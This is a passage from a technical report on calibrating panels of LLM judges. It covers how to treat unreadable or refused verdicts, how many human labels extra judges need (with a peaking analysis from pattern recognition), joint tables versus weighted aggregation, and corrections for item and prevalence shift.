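In a pilot study in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), two judges compared answers and gave their verdicts in ordinary text. The parser failed on about 24% of the replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost none from Claude Haiku 4.5. Many of Gemini's replies hit the 4,096-token limit before the verdict at the end. Ayyagari attributes this to the model repeating itself, and notes that the study gave it the smallest possible reasoning budget. Because that setting is unusual, the model's normal failure rate is probably lower than 24%.

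The failures can't have been spread evenly across items, although Ayyagari did not find them concentrated on any identifiable group of prompts. The judge assessed each item ten times, and most items kept at least nine readable verdicts. If each reply had independently had a 24% chance of failing, only about 27% of items would have kept that many. One item failed all ten times, which would be almost impossible by chance. Something about the items therefore affected whether the verdicts were readable.

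In the main study, Ayyagari forced the judges to return the verdict in a fixed field, and at least 99.8% of verdicts were then valid for every judge and benchmark. An evaluator who makes this change after calibration must recalibrate. Suppose the judge from the first example becomes readable on every item and is right 60% of the time. If the evaluator keeps the old forecasts of 0.796 after a pass and 0.634 after a fail, the log loss from this judge alone is 0.779, which is worse than forecasting 0.5 every time. Both forecasts are now too high because they were calibrated when a readable reply was itself evidence of a good output.

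Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model judged ten times per item whether an answer to a reasoning question was correct. Of all the replies, 94.2% were readable, but 23% of those from the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, were not. Its replies averaged 131 characters, compared with 738 to 3,324 for the other models, so the cause was probably not the runaway text that Ayyagari describes.

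A small change to the prompt made many of that model's verdicts unreadable. When the researchers also asked it to rate each item's difficulty, only 79 of 150 items on the easier part of the benchmark had the three readable verdicts their analysis required. In settings that didn't use this prompt with this model, they excluded at most 13 items.

#### How much the treatment changed the error rates

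Zhang and Martinez calculated each model's total error rate, which is its false acceptance rate plus its false rejection rate, in three ways. They counted unreadable replies as acceptances, counted them as rejections, or dropped them. The choice changed the total by at most 0.061, and by less than 0.02 for five of the seven models.

These figures also limit how closely unreadability was related to the label. Let u₀ be the share of unreadable replies on wrong answers and u₁ the share on right answers. Counting unreadable replies as acceptances adds u₀ to the false acceptance rate, and counting them as rejections adds u₁ to the false rejection rate. The sum of the two error rates therefore differs by exactly u₀ − u₁ between these treatments. If 0.061 is the largest difference between any two treatments, u₀ and u₁ are within about 6 percentage points of each other. If it is the largest change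 from dropping the replies, u₀ and u₁ could be up to 12 points apart.

In the invented example, the gap was 48 points. For a judge that is unreadable 23% of the time on balanced items, using unreadability as evidence lowers the expected loss by about 0.003 nats if the gap is 6 points and 0.010 nats if it is 12. By the earlier approximation, each fitted number adds 1/(2n) nats to the expected loss, so a third verdict would need roughly 50 to 200 labels before its benefit outweighed the added loss. A third verdict is therefore worth keeping with enough labels, but this study gives no reason to expect gains as large as in the example.

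A small change in the total error rate can matter. On the easier part of the benchmark, Gemma 3 1B had a total error rate of 0.908 with the standard prompt, so it accepted right answers only 9 percentage points more often than wrong ones. If the change of 0.061 came from this model, as its failure rate suggests, the treatment of unreadable replies could change its apparent ability to tell right from wrong by more than half.

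#### The same judge on different tasks

The failure rate varies with the benchmark and how the model is run, as well as with the model itself. Li ran a compressed 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on local hardware. A commercially hosted version of the same model gave readable verdicts on about 100% of the LLMBar items. The local version gave readable verdicts much more often on JudgeBench than on LLMBar, with 315 of 350 JudgeBench items readable. Mistral 7B gave a verdict on every LLMBar item but on only 230 of the 350 JudgeBench items.

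*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports similar variation among 25 judges on four tasks. Gemma 4 31B gave malformed replies on 9.2% of its calls when choosing the more relevant of two passages, and on none when judging facts, coherence or preferences. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model gave malformed replies most often when judging facts, on 11.4% of its calls. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a failure rate measured on one task applies to another.

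The language of the items may matter too. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with human annotators on code comments in Dutch, English, Greek, Polish and Chinese. The judges were inconsistent across languages, tended to be too critical, and did not reliably detect language errors. These findings concern the quality of verdicts more than their readability, but they are a reason to check both in every language the evaluator plans to use.

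#### Refusals

A judge may also decline to answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues recorded refusals separately from malformed replies, using the signal that the model's provider sends when it stops a response. Providers use different names for this signal, so a program that recognises only one name would count refusals from other providers' models as formatting errors.

On the relevance task, which uses passages about Covid, a Claude Sonnet model refused 24.7% of its calls and gave malformed replies on another 22.4%. Claude Haiku refused none of the same prompts. The paper warns that refusals are not random, so if an evaluation drops them, the items it loses will mostly be on sensitive topics.

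Their study measures whether a judge gives the same verdict when the researchers reword the instructions. They count a malformed reply as a disagreement and leave refusals out. They reject treating a refusal as a third verdict, because a judge that refused everything would then appear perfectly consistent. This objection does not apply to probability forecasts, because a judge that always refuses gives the same signal for every item and so cannot lower the log loss.

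A judge might refuse mostly when an output is dangerous and produce malformed text mostly when an output is long, so calibration should treat refusals as a separate category if there are enough labels. Merging the two is another garbling, but separating them adds one more number to estimate for each judge.

#### Fixed formats can change the verdict

Forcing a judge to use a fixed format may change its verdicts as well as how it reports them. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha et al., 2026) tested judges that assess how AI agents use software tools, comparing free-form replies with a structured prompt that asked for a separate score on each of four criteria. For one judge, the structured prompt raised agreement with a rule-based scorer by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. For another judge assessing a different model, it raised agreement on easy and medium items but lowered it by 0.8 points on hard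 ones. The structured prompt also contained more detailed criteria, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

A prompt that supplies a default verdict can also hide a judge's doubts. When the judges in this study had no reference answer, their prompt made full marks the default. Changing the default to half marks raised agreement on hard items by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest models under assessment, and by at most 1 point for the others. Defaulting to full marks is like recording missing verdicts as passes, except that the evaluator can't tell which scores are defaults.

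### Missing verdicts in a majority vote

In *Beyond Consensus*, the study of feedback on student programs, 9.7% of the judges' outputs were malformed. Majority voting was very sensitive to them, and recovering many of the missing verdicts reduced its largest error by 10 percentage points.

A majority vote has no neutral way to handle a missing verdict. Suppose seven of 14 judges pass a comment, two fail it and five are unreadable. If the rule requires eight passes, it rejects the comment, in effect counting the unreadable replies as fails. If the rule requires a majority of the readable verdicts, it accepts the comment by seven to two, but fewer judges decide the result than for other comments.

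Counting missing verdicts as fails is especially harmful when a judge approves nearly everything. The agreeable judge from the earlier example fails under 6% of all comments. If 9.7% of its replies are malformed, whether or not the comment is valid, and the evaluator counts them as fails, then about two thirds of its recorded fails are formatting errors, and the probability that a failed comment is invalid drops from 34% to 16%.

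The study's minority veto counts only explicit rejections. A malformed reply therefore can't cause a rejection, although it can still hide one.

### Li's 90% threshold

Li recommends reviewing any judge whose verdicts are readable on less than 90% of the calibration items, and removing it if the rate is about 70% or lower. Li kept the Llama judge on the LLMBar panel anyway, to show that the check detects real problems.

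According to Li, this judge is the only one in the main panels that fails the check. But in Li's coverage table, each of the six judges added to JudgeBench has verdicts on less than 90% of the items. GPT-4o mini has 309 verdicts out of 350, and Claude 3 Haiku has only 164. Li writes that these judges return either a complete response or a clearly marked error, so the gaps may come from failed requests rather than unreadable text. If the requests failed for reasons unrelated to the items, skipping the judge on those items loses only the missing verdicts. But if long or difficult items caused the failures, the gaps also carry information about the items.

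The threshold makes sense for a pipeline that skips missing verdicts, because a judge that is rarely readable contributes little to it. Such a judge also provides fewer labels for estimating its accuracy. With about 210 calibration items, a judge that is readable on 54% of them has about 114 usable verdicts. If its accuracy is 60%, the standard error of the estimate is 4.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 if every verdict were readable.

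But readability is a poor measure of information. The invented judge that is unreadable on 46% of items would fall well below Li's limit for removal, yet keeping its unreadable replies as a third verdict lowers the 0.8 judge's log loss from 0.500 to 0.416. An evaluator can test for this by fitting the calibrator with and without the third verdict and comparing the losses on held-out labelled items. Even if the third verdict helps, the evaluator should keep checking the failure rate, because a new token limit, prompt or model version can change what an unreadable reply means.

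## Seven judges and a few hundred labels

Each new kind of signal, such as another judge's verdicts or a separate category for unreadable replies, gives the evaluator more probabilities to estimate. The guarantee assumes that these probabilities are known. With only a few hundred labels, errors in the estimates can outweigh what an informative judge adds and raise the loss. This can happen even with a joint table, which repaired the five-copies panel when labels were unlimited.

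### A puzzle from pattern recognition

Researchers who built programs to classify images and signals met this problem decades ago. Their programs used several measurements of each object, called features, much as an evaluator uses several judges. In theory, another feature cannot raise the lowest attainable error rate, but in practice error rates often fell with the first few features and then rose as researchers added more. The usual explanation for this "peaking", given in *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (2012), is that a finite data set allows only imperfect estimates of the probabilities.

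Hughes (1968), in *On the mean accuracy of statistical pattern recognizers*, studied the problem with what amounts to a joint table. Each combination of measurements is a cell, and the program estimates each cell's probability in each class from its frequency in the training data. Hughes averaged the program's accuracy over all possible sets of cell probabilities. For a fixed number of training examples, this average rose to a peak as the number of cells grew and then fell.

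Van Campenhout (1978), in *On the Peaking of the Hughes Mean Recognition Accuracy*, showed that Hughes had compared models that are not statistically comparable. *Hughes phenomenon*, an article on the pattern recognition website 37steps, explains the flaw. For each number of cells, Hughes treated every set of cell probabilities as equally likely. Under this assumption, a single pass-or-fail judge's pass rates on good and on bad outputs are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the average gap between them is 0.33. Two judges give four cells, one for each combination of verdicts, and the average gap for the first judge falls to 0.26. On a panel of seven it is about 0.05. Adding judges in this model therefore makes the existing judges less informative, which does not happen on a real panel. Researchers have observed peaking many times, but Hughes's curves don't explain it.

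Trunk's *A Problem of Dimensionality* (1979) gave a simpler example without this flaw. Two classes are equally common. Within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The mean of feature i is 1/√i in one class and −1/√i in the other, so each feature is weaker than the one before, but none is useless.

Jain, Duin and Mao set out the mathematics in a 2000 review of pattern recognition. Let S = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d for d features. If the means are known, the best rule errs with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds √S. S grows without limit, so the error rate tends to zero. If the program has to estimate the means from n labelled examples, it errs with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

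S / √((1 + 1/n)S + d/n).

The term d/n comes from errors in the estimated means. It grows in proportion to the number of features, while S grows only logarithmically, so the error rate tends to one half, the same as guessing.

| Number of features | Error rate, means known | Error rate, 200 labels | Error rate, 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 16.0% | 17.0% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 4.5% | 6.1% |
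| 100 | 1.1% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10.3% | 33.2% |

With 20 labels, the error rate is lowest at about 40 features. The thousandth feature still carries information, but the program cannot use it because the feature's class means are only ±0.03, while the typical error in estimating them is 0.22.

Trunk's example is extreme. 37steps notes that the peak disappears if the program gives the later features much less weight. People don't normally know in advance which features are weak, but a penalty on large weights has a similar effect because it shrinks the weights of features that contribute little.

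### How many labels a new judge needs

For log loss, there is a simple approximation for the cost of estimation. Suppose an evaluator estimates a probability p by the observed frequency q among n labelled items. If q is close to p, forecasting q instead of p adds about

(q − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

to the expected loss. The expected value of (q − p)² is p(1 − p)/n, so p cancels and the average cost is 1/(2n) nats.

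In a joint table, a pattern that occurs on a share w of the items has about wn labels, so error in its estimate adds 1/(2wn) to the loss whenever the pattern occurs. Averaged over all items, this is w × 1/(2wn) = 1/(2n). Rare and common patterns therefore add the same amount to the average loss, because the estimate for a rare pattern is worse but the evaluator uses it less often. A table with d patterns adds d/(2n) in total.

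Amari and Murata (1993) proved in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion* that the same formula, with d as the number of fitted parameters, holds for a broad class of models fitted by maximum likelihood. They also proved that the loss on the training data is too low by the same amount. Loss measured on the calibration set therefore makes large panels look better than they are, by 1/n nats for each fitted parameter.

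A judge that lowers the optimal calibrated risk by g nats and adds d parameters is worth adding when n is greater than d/(2g). Adding the 0.6 judge to the 0.8 judge in the first worked example gives g = 0.0129. The table assumes this gain throughout, although it would probably differ in a larger panel.

| How the evaluator adds the 0.6 judge | Extra parameters | Labels needed to break even | Cost in nats with 200 labels |
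|---|---|---|---|
| With one fitted weight | 1 | 39 | 0.0025 |
| As the second judge in a joint table | 2 | 78 | 0.005 |
| As the fifth judge in a joint table | 16 | 620 | 0.04 |
| As the seventh judge in a joint table | 64 | about 2,500 | 0.16 |

Adding a seventh pass-or-fail judge doubles the table from 64 verdict patterns to 128. With 200 labels, estimating the new patterns adds about 12 times as much error as the judge's information removes. Fitting a single weight for the judge instead adds only a fifth as much error as the information removes.

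Weaker judges need more labels. A judge that is right 55% of the time adds only 0.0032 nats to the 0.8 judge, so even with a single weight to fit, it takes about 156 labels before including that judge helps on average. With unlimited labels, a judge that adds no information does no harm, because the fit can ignore it. With a finite sample, its fitted weight is rarely exactly zero, and at 200 labels each such judge increases the average loss by about 0.0025 nats.

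Under the Brier score, each pattern in a table adds p(1 − p)/n to the loss instead of 1/(2n). The break-even point is nearly the same. The 0.6 judge needs about 77 labels to break even as the second judge in a joint table.

Jain, Duin and Mao mention an older rule of thumb of at least ten training examples per class for each feature. For seven judges, that means 70 good and 70 bad outputs. With that many, estimating each weight adds about 0.0036 nats of loss, which is low enough that adding the 0.6 judge still helps, but slightly too high for the 0.55 judge. The rule doesn't depend on how much each feature adds.

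#### When the approximation fails

The formula assumes that the model is correct, meaning that some choice of its parameters gives the true probabilities. According to *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a similar formula holds for an incorrect model, but the loss then approaches that of the closest available model, and d becomes an "effective" number of parameters that can differ from the actual number. So counting the weights is only a rough guide if the judges' errors depend on each other in ways that single weights can't capture.

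The formula also assumes that n is large. With 128 patterns and 200 labels, the average pattern has fewer than two labels. Suppose a pattern has two labels and 85.7% of its items are good. Both labels will be "good" about 73% of the time, and an evaluator who uses the raw frequency will then forecast 100%. The expected log loss is infinite, because some of the pattern's items are bad.

Evaluators avoid this by smoothing, for example by adding one imaginary good item and one imaginary bad item to each pattern. The forecast after two good labels is then 75%, and the expected loss from estimation for the pattern is 0.11 nats, less than half the formula's 0.25. The figure of 0.16 nats for a seventh judge with 200 labels is therefore imprecise, but it still shows that the labels are far too few to estimate the new probabilities well.

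### An experiment with seven judges

Zhu and colleagues measured these drawbacks on real panels. Their results are better evidence about label budgets than the learning curves in Li's paper, which probably came from constant labels. Their seven judges were DeepSeek V4 Flash and six weaker open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Two of their datasets are new to this report. SummEval contains machine-written summaries that people rated for coherence from 1 to 5, and Arena100K contains pairs of chatbot answers, each with a human preference.

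The researchers divided each dataset into four blocks and repeated this for 30 random splits.

| Dataset | Labels for ordering the judges | Labels for fitting | Labels for validation | Labels for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 300 | 50 to 800 | 300 | 600 |
| LLMBar | 100 | 20 to 300 | 100 | 200 |
| SummEval | 192 | 32 to 800 | 192 | 384 |
| Arena100K | 200 | 50 to 400 | 200 | 400 |

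They used the first block to order the judges, for example from best to worst. The candidate panels were the first judge, the first two, and so on up to all seven. They fitted formulas for each panel on the second block, chose one formula on the third, and measured its loss on the fourth. Each pair in RewardBench, LLMBar and Arena100K appears in both orders, so 300 labels on LLMBar come from about 150 different comparisons. Both copies of a pair stay in the same block.

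Loss is squared error, which for pairs is the Brier score. On SummEval, the label is the human rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The guarantee applies there too, because the proof from the law of total variance does not need a yes-or-no label.

The researchers compared joint tables with six simpler methods, which they call scalar aggregation. These include a plain average of the verdicts, the one-coin rule, and regressions with one weight per judge, most of them followed by isotonic regression. Two of the six also have terms for pairs of judges.

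#### Measuring how sparse a table is

Each judge in this experiment could choose A, choose B, declare a tie or give an unreadable reply, so seven judges could produce 4⁷ = 16,384 patterns. On SummEval, seven scores from 1 to 5 could produce 78,125 patterns. Most of these patterns never occur, but many that occur have only a few labels.

The joint table smooths each forecast towards the average label, which it weights as half an item. If half of the labels are "good", a pattern whose only label is "good" gets a forecast of (1 + 0.25) ÷ 1.5 = 0.833. A pattern with no labels gets the overall average.

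Zhu and colleagues measure sparseness by dividing each pattern's share of new items by its number of labels and adding up the results. They then add the share of new items whose pattern has no labels. If four patterns are equally common and each has ten labels, the measure is 4 × 0.25/10 = 0.1. An evaluator can estimate the measure before collecting more human labels, because the shares come from the judges' verdicts on unlabelled items.

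On LLMBar, the measure was 0.321 for the chosen table with 20 fitting labels and 0.120 with 300. It fell much more slowly than the number of labels rose, partly because the chosen panel grew from an average of 2.4 judges to 4.1. With 300 labels, patterns that had at least one label contributed 0.091 of the 0.120. If the label variance within patterns was about 0.2, errors in the estimates for those patterns added about 0.018 to the squared error. This rough figure is close to the table's disadvantage of 0.021 against the simpler methods.

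### One judge, a subset or all seven

The simpler methods had the lower error in 16 of the 20 combinations of dataset and label budget, and in 11 of these the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The joint table had the lower error in the other four, one on SummEval and three on Arena100K, but those differences were all within the margin of error. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 30 splits as independent even though the splits reuse the same items. Wider intervals are unlikely to change the result on LLMBar, because the differences there are large, up to 0.021.

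The comparison at the largest budgets shows what adding judges did. The figures are squared errors, and lower is better.

| Method | RewardBench | LLMBar | SummEval | Arena100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.032 | 0.219 | 0.045 | 0.234 |
| Joint table, all seven judges | 0.028 | 0.211 | 0.059 | 0.245 |
| Joint table, selected subset | 0.025 | 0.203 | 0.045 | 0.233 |
| Best simpler method by validation, all seven judges | 0.022 | 0.186 | 0.043 | 0.232 |

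On SummEval and Arena100K, a joint table of all seven judges did worse than the best single judge. The difference on SummEval, 0.014, is about ten times the standard errors. On RewardBench and LLMBar, the seven-judge table did better than the best single judge but worse than a table for a smaller panel. The selected panels had between 2.5 and 4.1 judges on average.

The simpler methods used all seven judges' verdicts and had a lower average error than the best single judge on every dataset, though only slightly on SummEval and Arena100K. The harm therefore came from estimating too many probabilities from too few labels, not from the verdicts themselves.

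Dropping judges did not help the simpler methods. When the researchers also used the validation labels to choose the number of judges, the chosen panels averaged between 6.2 and 7 judges, and the error did not fall on any dataset. On RewardBench, for example, it was 0.0225, compared with 0.0218 for all seven judges. This supports Li's advice to keep every judge, but only for a panel of seven, a few hundred labels, and data where the labels vary. Shin and Sala chose the weights differently, and their results mostly support it too.

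Averaging the seven judges' verdicts and then applying isotonic regression is simple, but it had an error of 0.245 on LLMBar. Every pair of responses appears in both orders, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 would score 0.25, so the average was almost useless. Logistic regression with one weight per judge reached 0.181 on the same verdicts. Adding a term for each of the 21 pairs of judges raised its error slightly, to 0.183.

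The researchers also tried a compromise between the two approaches, which starts from a simpler method's forecast and corrects it for individual patterns, with larger corrections for patterns that have more labels. At the largest budgets, its errors were within 0.001 of the simpler methods' errors on all four datasets. It removed most of the joint table's disadvantage but gave no clear benefit.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that interactions between judges matter little on these datasets, because the joint tables did no better even when the best table was chosen using the test labels. But choosing the table this way removes only the errors made in selecting it. The tables' probabilities were still estimated from the same few hundred fitting labels, so the joint tables may have done no better either because the interactions are weak or because there were too few labels to detect them.

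### When a joint table is worth its labels

The joint table won clearly when the researchers made the label depend on several judges together. In one artificial dataset, the label depended on *parity*, which is whether the number of judges, out of six, who voted a certain way was even or odd. If each judge votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, any five votes give no information about the label until the sixth is known.

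With 16 labels, 77% of new items had a pattern that had not occurred among the labeled items, and the table's squared error was 0.224. With 512 labels, every pattern had occurred and the error was 0.061. The 77% is about what chance would produce, since 16 random draws from 64 equally common patterns miss 78% of the patterns on average.

The table's lead over the simpler methods shrank from 0.123 with 256 labels to 0.010 with 2,048. This is surprising because no formula that adds up weights for single judges and pairs can predict the parity of six independent, evenly split votes, however many labels it is fitted to. Simpler patterns in this dataset must therefore have predicted much of the label, so the dataset is not a pure test of a six-way interaction.

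A separate set of simulations gives clearer results for three ways the label can depend on the judges. In the additive case, each judge contributes separately to the label. In the XOR case, the label depends on whether two judges' signals differ, and in the AND case, on whether both signals are present.

| How the label depends on the judges | Labels | Joint table | Ridge regression with isotonic regression |
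|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 50 | 0.187 | 0.178 |
| Additive | 3,000 | 0.159 | 0.158 |
| AND | 50 | 0.139 | 0.137 |
| AND | 3,000 | 0.107 | 0.115 |
| XOR | 50 | 0.140 | 0.219 |
| XOR | 3,000 | 0.117 | 0.203 |

For AND, the simpler method is slightly better with 50 labels and the table is better with 3,000. For XOR, the judges interact so strongly that the table is far better even with 50 labels. The right method therefore depends on how strongly the judges interact as well as on the number of labels. Reversals like the one for AND are common elsewhere in machine learning. *The Shape of Learning Curves* describes a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees, which are more flexible, on 36 datasets. On 15 of them, logistic regression was better for small samples and trees were better for large ones.

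### The cost of searching for the best panel

Choosing between panels also uses up labels. Suppose 20 panels are each right 70% of the time, and an evaluator tests them on 100 items. If their results vary independently, the best of the 20 will be right on about 79% of the items. An evaluator who picks that panel will overestimate its accuracy, even though it is no better than the other 19.

Reunanen found in *A Pitfall in Determining the Optimal Feature Subset Size* that this error often explains peaking in published work. Researchers find a small set of features that seems to beat the full set, but the advantage may disappear on an independent test set. The same caution applies to any claim that a few selected judges beat the whole panel.

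Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on the harm from searching. Suppose an evaluator has C fitted candidates and chooses the one with the lowest loss on v validation labels. If the loss is always between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected loss of the chosen candidate exceeds that of the best one by at most

2√(ln(2C/δ) / (2v)).

For the 42 simpler candidates on LLMBar and 100 validation labels, the limit at 95% confidence is 0.385. This is too loose to be useful in practice, because answering 0.5 every time already has an error of 0.25. The limit depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so trying twice as many raises it only a little. But searching every subset of a large panel involves far more candidates. A panel of 38 judges has about 275 billion subsets, and the evaluator would need about four times as many validation labels as for 42 candidates to get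 the same limit at 95% confidence.

Including as many as 32 new orderings of the judges in the search for a joint table raised the measured error of the chosen table by 0.0007 to 0.0019, much less than the limit. Each increase is about the size of a standard error, but the error rose on all four datasets.

The choice of panel was also unstable, so an evaluator who repeated the procedure with new labels would often get a different panel. On LLMBar with 200 fitting labels, the most common panel size was three, but the search chose that size in only 23% of the splits. Limiting the search to panels of at most three judges would have lowered the error by 0.006.

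Zhu and colleagues suggest using about a quarter of the labels to order the judges, half to fit the formulas and a quarter for validation. The exact division mattered little. With 500 labels on LLMBar, four divisions gave errors between 0.186 and 0.188.

### With only a few dozen labels

The researchers also simulated an evaluator who starts a new task with between 8 and 64 labels. They compared three strategies. The default uses all the labels with a fixed method, the one-coin rule for pairs and ridge regression for scores. A free search chooses the panel and method by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on some of the labels and testing on the rest. A guarded search switches from the default only if the alternative performs better and their ranges of one standard error don't overlap.

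| Dataset | Labels | Default | Free search | Guarded search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 16 | 0.034 | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| RewardBench | 64 | 0.025 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| LLMBar | 16 | 0.260 | 0.254 | 0.256 |
| LLMBar | 64 | 0.205 | 0.214 | 0.205 |
| SummEval | 16 | 0.066 | 0.078 | 0.066 |
| SummEval | 64 | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Arena100K | 16 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.269 |
| Arena100K | 64 | 0.240 | 0.247 | 0.243 |

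The free search clearly beat the default only on LLMBar with 16 labels. The guard prevented most of the harm from searching, but the guarded search rarely beat the default either. With so few labels, choosing a simple method in advance was usually as good as anything the evaluator could learn from the data.

With 16 labels, all three strategies had errors above 0.25 on LLMBar and Arena100K. The evaluator would have done better to ignore all seven judges and answer 0.5 every time. With 64 labels, all three strategies did better than always answering 0.5.

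For larger budgets, Zhu and colleagues recommend comparing a strong single judge, an average or one-coin rule, and one or two regressions with a penalty on large weights. They would add pair terms or a joint table only if these do better on the validation labels and the patterns are not too sparse. The next labels should go to fitting if a joint table wins but many of its patterns have few labels, and to validation if several candidates are nearly tied.

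## Labels that are unrepresentative, mistaken or absent

More labels reduce estimation error, but they don't help if they describe the wrong items or repeat the annotators' mistakes. In either case, adding a judge can make the forecasts worse however many labels the evaluator has. With no labels, the evaluator has to rely on assumptions about the judges.

### When the items change

The earlier judge is right on 90% of short answers and 30% of long ones. Suppose the evaluator calibrated it when half of the answers were long, without recording length, and so gives each of its verdicts a 0.6 probability of being correct. If 80% of the new answers are long, the judge is right on 42% of them and the log loss is 0.746, compared with 0.693 if the evaluator ignores the judge. Using the judge increases the log loss once more than about 58% of the answers are long.

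*PromptOps* (2026) uses the term *judge drift* for when an unchanged judge agrees less with people because it now sees different cases.

An evaluator who knows how long the answers are has two remedies, and neither needs new labels.

| What the evaluator does when 80% of answers are long | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Keeps the old forecast of 0.6 | 0.746 |
| Ignores the judge | 0.693 |
| Reweights the labelled items to match the new mix | 0.680 |
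| Uses separate forecasts for short and long answers | 0.554 |

Reweighting counts each long labelled answer 1.6 times and each short one 0.4 times, which gives the correct accuracy of 42%. Separate forecasts for long and short answers work better because they stay correct whatever the mix. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines this kind of change, called *covariate shift*, as one where the items change but the probability of each label given an item's features does not. The guarantee still holds under covariate shift if the evaluator records the features that matter and knows the probability of each label given those features.

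#### A change in the share of good outputs

The share of good outputs can also change while the judges' error rates stay the same. Suppose an evaluator calibrates the 0.8 judge on a set where half the outputs are good, then uses it on a weaker model with only 10% good outputs. The judge is still right 80% of the time, so its log loss is still 0.500. But forecasting 0.1 every time, without the judge, would give a log loss of 0.325.

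Bayes' rule gives the correction, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) sets out for classifiers in general:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds).

The base-rate odds that an output is good fall from 1 to 1/9, so the odds after each verdict are also divided by 9. After a pass, they fall from 4 to 4/9, a probability of 0.308. After a fail, they fall from 1/4 to 1/36, a probability of 0.027. The corrected forecasts have a log loss of 0.252, so the judge is useful again. The same correction is enough for a panel of any size, even if its judges' errors are correlated, provided each pattern of verdicts is as common as before within each group, good outputs and bad.

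The evaluator may not know the new share of good outputs. A standard method estimates it from unlabelled items. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) credits this method to Saerens and colleagues (2002). The method averages the old forecasts on the new items, treats the average as the new base rate, corrects the forecasts and repeats. In this example the judge passes 26% of the new outputs, and the estimate starts at 0.5, falls to 0.356, 0.269 and 0.217, and eventually reaches 0.1. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), the method needs a classifier that was already calibrated and reasonably accurate.

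#### How the corrections perform on real tasks

The prevalence correction often fails when the whole task changes, because the judges' error rates change too. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) fitted recalibration maps on one task, such as mathematics, and tested them on another, such as summarization. The table compares each method with the judges' raw probabilities across 448 such transfers, with eight judges of 1 to 7 billion parameters.

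| Method | Average change in Brier score | Share of transfers it made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling fitted on the old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling fitted on the old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| The same Platt scaling with prevalence correction | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

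The prevalence correction helped when the researchers changed only the share of correct answers, lowering the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. Reweighting also worked in an artificial test but made no difference on the real tasks. A classifier could tell the two tasks' questions apart almost perfectly, so hardly any labelled items resembled the new ones.

Correction using sixteen new labels worked better than any correction without them, but the gain is less impressive than it looks. The raw probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.414, so answering 0.5 every time would have lowered it by 0.164. Temperature scaling probably helped mostly by making bad forecasts less confident. Each test also used only 24 items.

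In two other studies, prevalence correction removed only part of the calibration error. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) used each AI agent's true outcome rates, which reduced the overall calibration gap for predicted failures from 0.106 to 0.042, but the gap was still at least 0.10 in three cases. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), the correction lowered calibration error by 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points on two datasets, but most of the overall improvement came from calibrating on labelled data.

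An evaluator can't guarantee an accurate forecast for new items without some labels for them or assumptions about them. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a case where every new item looks the same, but the share of good items could be either one quarter or three quarters. Without new labels, the evaluator sees the same data in both scenarios and must give the same forecast, which is off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

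### Correcting an average

Estimating only the share of a model's outputs that are good is an easier problem, and two well-known methods address it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) recommends the Rogan–Gladen estimator, the earlier formula for correcting a judge's pass rate. The alternative, *prediction-powered inference*, measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on the labelled items and subtracts that difference.

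Suppose a judge passes 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, and half of the labelled outputs are good. The judge passes 60% of the labelled outputs, so it overstates quality by 10 points. In a new batch, 20% of the outputs are good and the judge passes 42%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 10 points and estimates 32%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives (0.42 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.60 = 20%, the true share.

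Lee and colleagues claim that their method has no bias when the share of good outputs shifts, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. The estimate still has some bias in small samples, because the error rates are also estimated. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) supports the claim with a separate test. The average bias of Rogan–Gladen stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while a method that calibrates the judge's scores was off by 14 points when 30% or 70% of the calibration items were good.

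*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, without a shift, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. The paper compares the methods on about 400 to 500 human preferences for each of three pairs of chatbots, using a tenth of them as labels. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 for a tuned version of prediction-powered inference. But 45 human labels alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide, so these judges seem to have added little or nothing. Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of seven judges on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human labels alone at the same labelling cost. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right at least 85% of the time to beat human labels alone.

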